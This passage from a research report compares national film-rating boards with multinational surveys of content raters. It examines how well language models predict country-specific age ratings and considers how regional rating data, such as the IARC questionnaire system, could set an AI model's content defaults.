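| NLPositionality | hate speech | 1.72% | 10.52% |
| PRISM | chatbot conversations | 1.42% | 2.73% |
| CREHate | hate speech | 0.40% | 5.58% |
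| Average | | 5.08% | 5.25% |

On average, culture matters about as much as demographics, but the average for culture depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset. Its raters judged a separate set of images for each country, so raters from one cultural zone could look harsher because their images were worse. Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture falls to 3.2%.

The evidence that culture has some effect of its own is stronger. Adding zones to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. Cultural differences therefore don't just reflect demographic ones, such as one country having younger raters than another.

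These percentages refer only to variation between raters. In D3, differences between raters account for about 22% of the variation in ratings, so cultural zone explains only about 1% of the total.

This small effect doesn't contradict the large contrasts in film ratings, because the zone term measures only overall strictness. Raters in two countries, like two boards, can be equally strict on average and still object to different things. Finding differences in content weights would require a separate zone effect for each kind of content.

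### The one item in ten

Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items and estimated that roughly 10% are likely to be wrongly labelled safe if the raters lack cultural variety.

For this analysis they sorted countries into four quadrants, using two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. If $k_q$ of the $n_q$ raters from quadrant $q$ call an item unsafe, the probability that most people in that quadrant would agree with them is

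$$H_q = \Pr(\theta_q > 0.5), \qquad \theta_q \sim \text{Beta}(1+k_q,\; 1+n_q-k_q),$$

where $\theta_q$ is the unknown share of people in the quadrant who consider the item unsafe. The sensitivity score is then

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \ne q} (1-H_r),$$

the probability that quadrant $q$ alone has an unsafe majority. An item counts as culturally sensitive when one quadrant's score exceeds 0.5. A quadrant needs at least three raters for an item, and they generally can't all share the same gender, age group or ethnicity.

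One comment in D3, for example, complains that the Roman Catholic Church is taking decades to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did, so the comment would have passed as harmless without the second group. $H$ is 0.002 for the first quadrant and 0.984 for the second, which gives a score of 0.98.

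The share of sensitive items is 10.9% in D3, 11.1% in CREHate, 13.1% in DICES-990 and 13.9% in DIVE, but only 3% in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Most of these items are less clear than the comment about the Church, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the average across datasets from 10.5% to 3.4%.

Chance could account for a good part of either figure. Suppose that 40% of people consider a comment unsafe regardless of culture, and that two quadrants each have ten raters. The comment will still count as sensitive if at least six raters object in one quadrant and at most four in the other, which happens about 21% of the time. Even with the 0.7 cut-off, the comment will count as sensitive about 9% of the time. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants and counting again would show how many sensitive items to expect from chance alone.

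Overall strictness contributes too. Of the 485 sensitive comments in D3, 289 were unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant, which also called more comments unsafe in general. But the method misses some real disagreements, because it doesn't count items that two quadrants consider unsafe and two consider safe. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 10%, and Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

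### Starting from local material

A drawback of showing everyone the same items is that somebody has to choose them, and a set of American comments will contain few of the things that offend people only in Korea or Pakistan. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote their own test prompts for AI models. The 6,448 prompts, in eight languages, pair a short text with an image. The text and image are each harmless alone but may not be together. For example, one prompt pairs "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock, and the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

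Three local raters judge each reply in the human-rated sample, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness. A model that recommends the clock gives a safe but inappropriate answer. An age rating doesn't make this distinction, since one board may give a film a 16 because it finds a scene indecent and another because it fears the scene will harm children.

Less than 1% of the text-and-image pairs appear in more than one country, so the results can't show how two countries would judge the same reply. Agreement among raters is also hard to compare. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Singapore's figure may partly reflect its choice of raters, who came from Malay and Tamil language groups, with none from the Chinese majority. In Korea, agreement was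 above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, but different people rated the two sets.

One study in this line of research uses films. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had 88 people write down the social norms they saw in film plots, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. A typical norm might be that it is immoral to have an affair while married.

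The study is a limited check on age ratings because each group read only plots from its own country, so again there are no matched titles. Its norms are about how people should behave rather than what a film may show. Someone can firmly disapprove of affairs and still think a film about one is fine for a twelve-year-old. The participants also lived in English-speaking countries, although they had spent at least five of the past fifteen years in the country they represented. The researchers showed them pictures of flags, festivals and historical sites beforehand to bring that culture to mind.

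### Can models stand in for the raters?

Paying people in many countries is expensive, so it would be convenient if language models could predict their answers. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models predict whether each quadrant would consider an item unsafe. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on human ratings and only prompted Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe items a model identifies with the share of its unsafe labels that are correct. On DICES-990 and CREHate, all four scored higher than a baseline that labels every item unsafe, but they didn't do so consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants.

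Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably replace human raters. That is fair for the models they tested, but these were all small, and the two prompted ones ran at low reasoning effort. The target was also noisy. A quadrant's majority sometimes came from only three people, so even a perfect model of public opinion would have got some of those items wrong.

Models may be more useful for deciding which items people should check. When half the comments were culturally sensitive and half were safe to every quadrant, Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67, so the improvement was small, and only Gemma's was statistically significant. Models trained on D3 failed to pick out sensitive items in the other datasets, so a developer would probably need human ratings of similar material before such a filter could save much work.

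Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, are more optimistic. Their Demo-SafetyBench contains 43,050 prompts tagged with gender, race, age and education, though not country. Three language models rated the prompts, and the researchers conclude that this kind of evaluation can be scalable and "demographically robust". But they collected no new human ratings to compare with the models' scores. They also count low sensitivity to demographics as good, so a model that ignored the tags would score perfectly on that measure even if the groups disagreed.

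The sensitivity figures are also doubtful. The paper reports 0.119 for GPT-4o and defines sensitivity as the variance of the subgroups' average scores. But the averages it lists for GPT-4o range only from 0.36 to 0.46, so their variance could be at most about 0.003.

Two studies that did compare models with people found serious errors. Parrish and colleagues built an automated judge that missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters found in models that seldom broke the rules. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote norms that were about as accurate as people's but more generic. It avoided stereotypes when writing norms but relied on them when rating norms as a person from a given country. For instance, Chinese participants moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time, but the model predicted that a Chinese person would most likely disagree. Using its answers in place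 of a Chinese sample would have added a stereotype to the data.

### Boards and surveys side by side

| | Board ratings | Direct surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44 countries and thousands of films in Follows's data, but only titles that distributors submit | 21 countries in D3; any material is possible, but much of it is in English |
| Cost to researchers | Almost nothing for the ratings; more for scoring content | Payment for every judgement |
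| Time span | Decades, with changes in the rules | Usually a single round |
| Spread within a country | Hidden behind one rating | Visible, if the sample is broad enough |
| Accountability | Often a legal or commercial effect, and sometimes an appeal | No consequences for the rater |
| Relevance to AI output | Finished works, judged with children in mind | Can include real chatbot replies, mostly judged by adults |

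The boards' greatest advantage is probably their long record. Parrish and colleagues warn that their own labels capture norms at a single moment and will need regular updating, whereas boards produce new ratings every week as part of their normal work.

Accountability has both advantages and drawbacks. A board member whose decision could cost a distributor money has good reason to watch carefully, while a D3 participant had 40 comments to get through and nothing at stake. But the board member may be taking care to follow a statute, while anonymous raters are free to give their own opinions regardless of the law, which is an advantage when measuring what the public thinks.

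The two sources also measure different things. In DIVE, Saakyan and colleagues used ratings of how harmful an image was to the rater personally, whereas a board decides whether a film is suitable for a twelve-year-old. A father might be unmoved by a stabbing on screen and still not want his daughter to see it. So a country's board can be strict and its survey respondents relaxed without either being wrong.

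Hofstede's cultural scores provide one rough check on whether the two kinds of evidence agree. Leenders and Eliashberg compared these scores with film board ratings, and Davani and colleagues later compared them with the ratings they had collected. More individualist countries had both stricter boards and more easily offended raters. The studies found opposite results on the other two dimensions they both tested. Boards were more lenient but raters took more offence where uncertainty avoidance was high, and boards were stricter but raters took less offence where masculinity was high.

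This fits Leenders and Eliashberg's suggestion that boards compensate for their public's attitude to risk. The support is weak, because only four countries appear in both studies and people may react quite differently to an insulting comment and a violent film. A proper test would need the public and the boards to judge the same material.

### A study that would join them

People in several countries could rate scenes from titles that their boards disagree about. The UK, Sweden, the United States and Singapore would be a good start, because their boards seem to weigh violence and sex so differently. Raters would read a synopsis, watch a scene in their own language and give the youngest age it suits. They would answer in years, without seeing their country's rating categories, so that a category missing from one country's system couldn't create a difference between countries' answers.

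British and Swedish raters could each name an age for a violent scene and a sexual scene. Their average answers would give a double difference for the public, which could be compared with the −8 years from the boards' ratings of *The Purge: Anarchy* and *Sex Tape*. If the public's figure across many pairs of scenes were close to the boards', the boards would seem to reflect real differences in norms. A figure near zero would suggest that the boards differ because of their rules or procedures, and one with the opposite sign would support the compensation theory.

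The number of scenes would matter more than the number of raters. Suppose each country has 200 raters, who each watch ten violent and ten sexual scenes. If one person's answers vary by about three years from scene to scene, and relative dislike of violence and sex varies by about two years from person to person, the choice of raters adds a standard error of 0.24 years to the average double difference. But a country may also react to a particular scene for unrelated reasons, such as a popular local actor. If these reactions have a standard deviation of one year, using ten scenes of each kind adds a standard error of 0.63 years. Spreading the same number of ratings over forty scenes of each kind reduces that to 0.32 years.

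Such a study would be fairly cheap. If 800 raters each did a one-hour session for the $20 to $25 that Liu and colleagues offered, their pay would total $16,000 to $20,000. Recruitment, translation and the rights to the clips would cost extra.

About half the titles should be a random sample of those that all the boards have rated. If the researchers picked only the titles on which the boards disagree most, the public would look more moderate than the boards even if their norms were identical. People who refuse to watch explicit scenes should get written descriptions instead, since leaving these people out would make their country look more tolerant than it is.

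The same raters could also judge AI output. A language model would write each scene as a short story, and raters would decide whether a chatbot should give the story to a thirteen-year-old who asks for it, and whether it should give it to an adult. If Britons and Swedes disagreed about the minimum age for a film scene but agreed that any adult may have the story, the boards' disagreements would matter mainly for chatbots for children.

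## Can language models predict how each country rates a film?

In 2026, Nayeem and colleagues tested nine language models on CineSubBench, their collection of 1,012 films. Given only a film's subtitles, the best model matched ten countries' real age ratings 78% of the time, and the worst 34%.

Each model read a film's complete subtitles, typically 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. It picked one rating for each country from that country's list, which has four categories in France and seven in the Netherlands. The researchers repeated the test with subtitles in English, Arabic, Indonesian, Persian, Romanian and Vietnamese. They withheld the title, year and cast, and told the models not to use outside knowledge.

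### Scores and baselines

Exact match is the share of predictions that name the right category. Ordinal error is the average number of steps between the prediction and the right category. For country $c$ and $N$ films,

$$\text{EM}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat r_{ic} = r_{ic}], \qquad \text{MAE}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_{ic} - r_{ic}|,$$

where $r_{ic}$ is the position of film $i$'s real rating in that country's list and $\hat r_{ic}$ is the position of the predicted one. Predicting a 16 for a film rated 12 is an error of one step in Germany but two in the Netherlands, which has a 14 in between. Ordinal errors are therefore better for comparing models than for comparing countries.

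| Model | Developer | Exact match | Ordinal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 77.87% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 65.42% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Google | 64.65% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 58.03% | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 54.32% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 47.88% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 4 119B | Mistral | 47.37% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 43.87% | 0.76 |
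| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 34.12% | 0.93 |

Always predicting each country's most common rating gives an average accuracy of 43.2% across the ten countries. GPT-5 Nano barely beats this majority baseline, and Llama 4 Scout falls below it.

The scores seem to come from about 200 of the 1,012 films, since the 19 biographical films in the test make up 9.5% of it. The baselines are multiples of half a percent, so they probably cover the same films. Gemini's lead over Sol is too large to be chance, but a gap of two or three points in a single country could be.

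### France and Brazil

| Country | Most common rating | Majority baseline | Average of nine models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Errors that were too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | R | 49.0% | 71.8% | 90.8% | 39.0% |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 47.0% | 64.9% | 89.2% | 56.5% |
| Australia | M | 42.5% | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.2% |
| South Korea | 15 | 36.0% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 46.2% |
| Sweden | 15 | 40.0% | 58.5% | 70.6% | 64.0% |
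| Germany | 12 | 45.5% | 54.1% | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| Netherlands | 12 | 42.5% | 50.6% | 74.0% | 70.4% |
| Brazil | 14 | 31.0% | 47.4% | 68.6% | 21.2% |
| Singapore | M18 | 26.0% | 45.4% | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| France | all ages | 72.0% | 31.6% | 73.8% | 95.3% |

The models fail at predicting French ratings. France's board leaves most films open to everyone, for reasons that remain disputed, so always predicting that rating would be right 72.0% of the time. The nine models averaged 31.6%, and five did worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four French categories at random. Gemini beat the 72.0% baseline by 1.8 points, or three to four films in 200.

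The share of errors that were too strict, 95.3%, is high partly because a wrong prediction for a film in the lowest category can only be too strict. Even with random guessing, 72% to 91% of the errors for France would be too strict, depending on how the restricted films divide between 12, 16 and 18. Stronger evidence of a strict bias is that about 65% of all predictions for France were too strict, while only 28% of the films had any restriction. On average, the models must therefore have restricted more than half of the films that France leaves open to all.

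In terms of the ordered model, the language models may estimate a film's severity well enough but put the French thresholds too low. Qwen3 and Mistral 4 mostly predicted lower ages than Common Sense Media recommends, yet they scored only about 20% and 22% in France, so general strictness doesn't explain the low French scores. It would be easy to add a line to the prompt giving the share of films that each country puts in each category, and this might fix much of the French score without teaching a model anything about what the French board objects to.

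Sol scored 56.1% in Brazil, only about five points higher than in France. Because Brazil's baseline is lower, though, Sol's gain over the baseline was larger, at 25.1 points. Unlike in France, most of its errors were too lenient (nearly four in five).

The models' ratings are too strict for France and too lenient for Brazil, as one would expect if they underestimated the differences between countries. Studies outside film provide good evidence that models do this. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. The survey had more than 25,000 participants. All four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured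 size. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) likewise found that no model consistently reproduced the amount of moral disagreement between countries in Pew Research Center surveys.

### Changing only the subtitles

The models' predictions varied with the language of the subtitles, even though a film's rating doesn't depend on it. All nine models scored lowest with Persian subtitles. Compared with English, Persian subtitles lowered the models' average accuracy by 7.0 points for American ratings and 6.6 for British ones, but only 1.7 for French ones. Romanian subtitles raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Brazil and 1.7 for Germany.

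If translators had softened the swearing, the models would presumably have predicted lower ratings. That would make predictions more accurate for Germany, where the models are usually too strict, and less accurate for the United States, where they are more often too lenient. It should also make them less accurate for Brazil, but Romanian subtitles improved the predictions there. Nayeem and colleagues point out that the subtitle tracks differ in density as well as translation, and that models handle some languages better than others.

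Changing the subtitle language can greatly affect the predictions for a single film. Sol correctly predicted the ratings of *The Master*, a 2012 drama, in two of the ten countries with English subtitles and in six with Vietnamese subtitles. Every prediction that changed moved to a lower rating, including the American one, which went from NC-17 to R. The researchers chose this film as an illustration, and on average Sol did 2.1 points worse in the other five languages than in English.

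None of those five languages is the main language of any of the ten countries, so the experiment can't show whether French subtitles would help with French ratings. The everyday-norms study by Eriksson and colleagues is more useful here. The models' accuracy improved modestly when the questions were in the languages of the original survey. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers in either English or Arabic.

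### What the subtitles leave out

Subtitles don't capture a silent stabbing or most nudity. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) gives some idea of how much worse models do without the images. It compared models' judgements of 300 videos with those of native speakers in France, Italy and Sweden. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.17 from the caption and a transcript of the audio, 0.38 with the full video, and 0.42 with eight still frames plus the text. The loss is probably smaller for feature films, which have far more dialogue than TikTok clips.

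Missing images should also hurt predictions for some countries more than others, which matters for any comparison of norms. Subtitles include the swearing but leave out much of the violence. The models do best on American ratings, which depend unusually heavily on swearing. Gemini's third-lowest score is for Sweden, whose board reacts mainly to violence, even though Sweden has only four categories, which should make prediction easier. The missing images could explain these results, but the models have presumably also read much more about American ratings than Swedish ones.

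Adding images does not fully solve the problem. In *QwenSafe*, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified mild sexual content in only 21% of the phone apps that had it, and the study's own specially trained model identified it in 35%. *Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction* (2025) describes a classifier that uses images and is designed especially to distinguish PG-13 from R, but it covers only American ratings. The obvious next step is to give a model the video and ask it for the ratings in all ten countries.

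### Remembering the answer

Many of the films are famous, and their ratings are widely available online. Withholding the title may not do much to stop a model from recalling those ratings, because character names in the dialogue can identify the film.

Nayeem and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models were relying on memory of the films. First, they gave five models only the title and year of 50 films and asked for plots, synopses, key messages and genres. The written answers were nearly as good as those based on the subtitles, and all five models identified genres better from the title and year than from the subtitles. Second, the researchers swapped the names of two central characters throughout the subtitles of 20 films. Sol's and Gemini's accounts of the story became clearly worse, by 0.48 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale. This is consistent with relying on memory, but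 swapped names can also confuse a reader who has never heard of the film.

Neither check covered age ratings, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's 77.87% comes from memory. Its three best countries are the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which may be a sign of memorization. A model that remembered 60% of the American ratings and correctly judged 77% of the rest would score 90.8%, the same as Gemini's score for the United States. But most of the models can't have been reproducing memorized French ratings, because they would have predicted "all ages" far more often.

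Three further checks would help:

- Ask for the ratings from the title and year alone.
- Compare films released before and after each model's training data ends. The collection runs to 2026, so it may contain enough recent ones.
- Remove the swearing from the subtitles of a film like *Glengarry Glen Ross*, which got its R for language alone. A model that still predicts an R is probably remembering.

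The answer key is imperfect because its ratings come from IMDb rather than directly from the boards, and some are decades old. IMDb lists *The Abyss*, a 1989 underwater thriller, as "Livre" (open to all) in Brazil and 15 in Britain. Sol predicted a 14 for Brazil, which the benchmark counts as an error, but a Brazilian board might give the film that rating today.

### The missing test of disagreement

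A model can have a high exact match without predicting where countries disagree. Suppose a model predicts that *Sex Tape* gets a 15 in both the UK and Sweden, and that *Dawn of the Planet of the Apes* gets a 12 in the UK and an 11 in Sweden. Three of the four ratings are right, for an exact match of 75%, close to Gemini's average. But Sweden actually rated *Sex Tape* 7, so the model misses the only large disagreement between the two countries.

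A better test would score reversals, in which two boards put the same two films in opposite order. For films $i$ and $j$ and boards $b$ and $c$, a reversal occurs when

$$(r_{ib} - r_{jb})(r_{ic} - r_{jc}) < 0.$$

Only the direction of the difference between two films' ratings matters, so there is no need to convert one country's categories into another's. A single ordering of films by severity can't produce a reversal, in which two boards rank the same pair of films in opposite orders. A model can therefore predict a reversal only by treating the boards as weighing content differently, or by mistake.

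Slips should put the two films the wrong way round about as often as the right way, so they can be subtracted out:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{real}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{real}}$ is the number of real reversals, $n_{\text{right}}$ is the number the model predicts in the correct direction, and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number it predicts backwards. If there are 1,000 real reversals and the model gets 300 right and 100 backwards, $D$ is 0.2. A perfect model scores 1, while a model based only on severity and strictness scores 0, however high its exact-match rate.

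This would need no new model runs, since the existing predictions for 200 films cover 19,900 pairs of films and 45 pairs of boards. Many pairs will be ties, and each film appears in many pairs, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole films. Some real reversals also reflect chance in a single board decision, which no model could predict. A sensible target would be the $D$ that an ordered model fitted to content scores achieves on films left out of the fitting. The test should include recent films too, because memorized ratings could produce a high $D$ as easily as a high exact-match score.

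Eriksson and colleagues ran a similar test on everyday norms. For each scenario, they correlated a model's estimates with the survey results across the 90 societies. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model, so the models were poor at predicting which societies would object to what. They did much better on behaviour that people consider vulgar, especially kissing and flirting. Models might therefore predict disagreements about sex in films better than disagreements about violence, though a survey about real-life behaviour is only loose evidence for that.

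### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that can predict Sweden's film ratings may still not apply Swedish norms when a parent in Stockholm asks it for a scary story, because that request, unlike a request for Sweden's rating of a film, doesn't make it obvious that a Swedish norm is wanted.

*The Culture Within* (2026) measured how much better models did on documented behaviour from English-speaking countries than on behaviour from elsewhere. When the models chose from a list, the gap was 7.9 percentage points for Llama, −1.4 for Gemma and 11.2 for Qwen. When they wrote their own answers, it was 21.8, 26.3 and 23.6 points. Giving the models the country and the correct norm reduced this gap to 3.4 points or less. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of failure in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, which often identified a taboo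 correctly but didn't act on it.

If a prompt doesn't name a society, language models seem to default to their own idea of American views. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society's name, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The actual American survey results matched less closely, ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies.

Predicting ratings is like choosing from a list, so the benchmark probably overstates how far a model would apply national norms unprompted. A fuller test would be to ask each model how a country would rate a scene and then, in a separate conversation, ask it to write a similar scene for a child in that country. The interesting cases would be those where the model predicts the rating correctly but writes a scene that doesn't reflect it.

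### Boards that use AI

Rating boards have a practical interest in the same problem because streaming services need ratings for huge catalogues in many countries. In 2025 the BBFC began a pilot of CLEARD, an AI tool that uses data from one expert viewing to produce ratings for several countries (BBFC, 2025). A person watches the film, so the missing images are not a problem and the software only has to apply each country's standards. In its announcement, the BBFC calls the ratings accurate but gives no figures.

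The roles were reversed for HBO Max's British catalogue, where AI flagged violence, nudity, language and other issues, and BBFC staff decided every rating. The job took six months, and the BBFC estimates that it would have taken staff about 1,570 working days without the AI. A tool called Mira, which the BBFC has been developing with a government grant, also records how strong each issue is and when it occurs. An early tagging tool identified content issues with 80% accuracy, according to the University of Bath's *Bath announces collaboration with BBFC on AI content classification project*.

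Under the rules in Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool*, an approved tool may let "a person or artificial intelligence" classify a film, and the result counts as a decision of the national board. The board can check and replace these decisions. One of the four approved tools, made by Spherex, helps classify content for over 100 countries, according to the Australian Minister for Communications' *New classification tool approved online content ratings*.

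Tools like these could make national norms easier to study, since somebody has to specify how each country's standards apply to a given scene. But they make the ratings worse evidence of those norms. If one company's software rates a film for a hundred countries, the differences between those ratings reflect the company's understanding of each country's standards, and a mistake in that understanding affects every film. A tool could also keep rating violence strictly for Sweden long after Swedes had stopped minding it. Future benchmarks might grade one model's predictions against another model's output, so anyone collecting ratings should record which ones came from a tool.

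## How could rating data guide a model's behaviour in different regions?

Online game stores show different age ratings for the same game in different countries, mostly without a human reviewer. The questionnaire system that produces these ratings, run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), is probably the closest working precedent for an AI model that follows regional content norms.

### One questionnaire, many ratings

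IARC launched in 2013 with the boards for Brazil, North America, Germany and most of the rest of Europe. Australia, South Korea and Taiwan joined later, and Saudi Arabia's regulator began assigning ratings through the system in 2026. Patricia Vance, who ran the ESRB and chaired IARC, recalled that IARC rated more games on Google's first day using the system than the ESRB had in its history.

According to IARC's *FAQs*, the boards' representatives develop the questions together, and the software contains separate rules for each board. A developer with a mild game finishes the questions in a few minutes and gets all the ratings at once. The boards monitor ratings after release and correct mistakes. A developer who disagrees with a rating can request a check, sometimes with video clips or a copy of the game as evidence.

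The system separates the description of the content from the judgement about it, so the developer gives the same answer for every country and only the rule differs. Suppose a game shows adults drinking alcohol. Under IARC's published definitions, that content fits Brazil's 12 category, but Indonesia allows no reference to alcohol below 18+, and Saudi Arabia lists drinking in its 18 category. Simulated gambling gets at least an R 18+ in Australia but fits the ESRB's Teen category.

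An AI system could divide the work in the same way, with one component describing a draft story or image and a table of regional rules determining what happens next. Somebody would have to keep the table up to date. IARC's definitions still put simulated gambling under PEGI 12, which has been out of date for new games since 2020, so a developer who copied them into a model's instructions would give it the wrong rule for Europe. PEGI changed its rules again this year, so a game with the same content could now get a different rating. VGC reports that games with time-limited offers now get at least a 12, and games with chat but no way to block or report people get an 18.

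For apps with milder content, the regional rules usually make no practical difference. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings for 9,453 apps that were available in Google's store in Australia, France, Germany, the UK and the US. It counted two ratings as inconsistent only if their age bands didn't overlap, as when one covers ages 12 to 15 and the other starts at 16. It found inconsistent ratings for 19.25% of the apps, and 9.99% reached the top level of the study's scale of inconsistency. The sample contained no apps that the ESRB system rated M or AO, so the figures are weak evidence about strong content.

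Where no local board takes part, IARC assigns a generic rating, according to an ESRB announcement. If a country refuses to classify a game, the developer can exclude that country and release the game in the others, according to ONE store's *Guide on RC-rated Game/App Sales Restrictions through the IARC System*.

The analogy with AI is weakest on where the rules come from. The rating boards gave IARC their rules directly, but developers can see its questionnaire only through a participating store. An AI company would have to negotiate access or estimate the boards' content weights from published ratings, and those estimates would be uncertain.

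### Four uses for the data

Rating data could help developers test a model, choose items for human review, label output or change the model's default behaviour. Each use interferes more with the user's experience than the one before, so each needs better evidence.

A developer could use rating data to test whether a model favours one country's standards, without changing anything for users. The developer would collect pairs of scenes that the American and Swedish boards rank in opposite order, then ask the model which scene in each pair suits an older audience, without mentioning a country. A model that favoured neither country would agree with each board on about half of the pairs. With 200 independent pairs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so 70% agreement with the American board would be clear evidence that the model leans towards American standards.

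The same test could measure the model's behaviour instead of its opinions. The developer would ask the model for both scenes and record which one it refuses or tones down. The results of Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the model would lean American. This may not be a fault, but a company with users in fifty countries should know about it. Wu and Bodhwani consider labels such as country most defensible for this sort of auditing, and less so as assumptions about what members of a group think.

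Human reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of what a model produces, and rating data could help choose what they check. Disagreement alone is too common to be a useful criterion. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had about three people rate each of 1,761 AI replies, and the ratings differed for 85.3% of them. It would be more useful to select items for which two countries' boards are predicted to give ratings on opposite sides of an important age, such as 18, and send those items to reviewers from both countries. A false alarm would waste a few minutes of the reviewers' time, and a missed item would be handled as it is now.

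Labelling is the mildest use of rating data that people would notice. Google already shows national film ratings in its store, and its *About movie & TV show ratings* explains that these follow local standards and that Google doesn't verify them. A chatbot could give the user a horror story in full, with a note at the start that it contains strong violence and that similar films tend to get a 16 in Germany and a 12 in France.

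Such a note must be clearly worded as an estimate, because no board has seen the story. Official symbols would be misleading, particularly in Germany, where the FSK's ratings have official status. In most regions, stores without an IARC licence can't display IARC ratings, partly because the boards may need to correct them later. A plain description of the content avoids both problems and may be more useful to a parent.

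A label that gave several countries' likely ratings would come close to an Overton-pluralistic answer. It would also be fairly new, since Wu and Bodhwani's classification of the research includes no papers that pursue Overton pluralism at the level of countries or regions. It includes seven that pursue steerable pluralism at that level and ten that pursue distributional pluralism, with some papers counted under both.

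Changing a model's defaults affects users most. When someone asks for a ghost story without saying how gory it should be, the model has to choose. A developer could use Swedish ratings to lower the default level of gore in Sweden, and Singaporean ratings to lower the default level of sexual content in Singapore. An image generator would need similar defaults for blood and nudity. In role-play, the default might determine when the model skips over a scene or asks whether to continue. Users could still ask for stronger content within the model's general rules, but many would never realise it was available, so a mistaken default could go unnoticed for a long time.

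### Two invented boards

A made-up example shows how content weights could set a default. Suppose that a scene gets a score from 0 to 10 for violence, $v$, and another for sex, $s$. Board A cares mostly about violence and Board B cares more about sex:

$$Z_A = 0.7v + 0.2s, \qquad Z_B = 0.4v + 0.6s.$$

Both boards reserve a scene for adults if its total is above 5.

| Invented scene | Violence | Sex | Board A | Board B |
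|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brutal fight that ends with a kiss | 8 | 2 | 6.0, adults only | 4.4, open to teenagers |
| A bedroom scene that ends with a slap | 2 | 8 | 3.0, open to teenagers | 5.6, adults only |

A model using these weights for teenagers would tone down only the fight in region A and only the bedroom scene in region B.

Averaging the two boards' weights would be unfair to Board B here. The average weights are 0.55 for violence and 0.4 for sex, which give the fight 5.2 and the bedroom scene 4.3. The averaged model would therefore restrict the fight and allow the bedroom scene everywhere, just as Board A does. Board B's weights would affect neither decision, even though they make up half of the average.

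Most scenes wouldn't need a regional rule. If scenes were spread evenly over both scales, the boards would disagree about 27% of them. Real requests are mostly mild, so the share would probably be lower.

The weights are also less certain than they appear in the table. If Board B's true weight on violence were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the fight would score 5.2 and become adults-only. An estimate from real ratings could easily be off by that much. A cautious developer would change a default only when the result held for all plausible weights.

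Labels also need to allow for inconsistent decisions, even by a board whose weights are known. If the invented weights came from an ordered logit, Board A would have a 73% probability of restricting the fight and Board B a 35% probability. If the two decisions were independent, both would match the table only 47% of the time. Telling users that a scene "would probably" get an adult rating would be more honest than stating the rating as a fact.

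### Prompts, classifiers and reward models

The simplest way to use the weights is to put them in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Bare numbers might not help much, so the developer would translate them into guidance, for example that readers in region A usually consider graphic violence much stronger material than sex. This takes little effort, and anyone with access to the prompt can read and correct it within minutes. It may also work fairly well, since stating the norm explicitly helped the models in *The Culture Within*. But what counts as graphic still depends on the model's interpretation of the guidance, which may vary from one conversation to the next.

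A policy classifier is a separate model that checks drafts against a set of rules. Here it would score each draft for violence and sex, and ordinary software would apply the regional weights and threshold. This is the closest equivalent to IARC's system. The developer could test the classifier once for all regions and update a region's rule without retraining anything. If a user complained, staff could check whether the score or the rule was wrong. However, the classifier only checks text the model has already written, so it can trigger a label or a second draft but can't ensure that the second draft is good.

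The weights could also enter training through a reward model, which scores a model's answers so that training can reinforce the better ones. For request $x$, answer $y$ and region $c$, the reward might be

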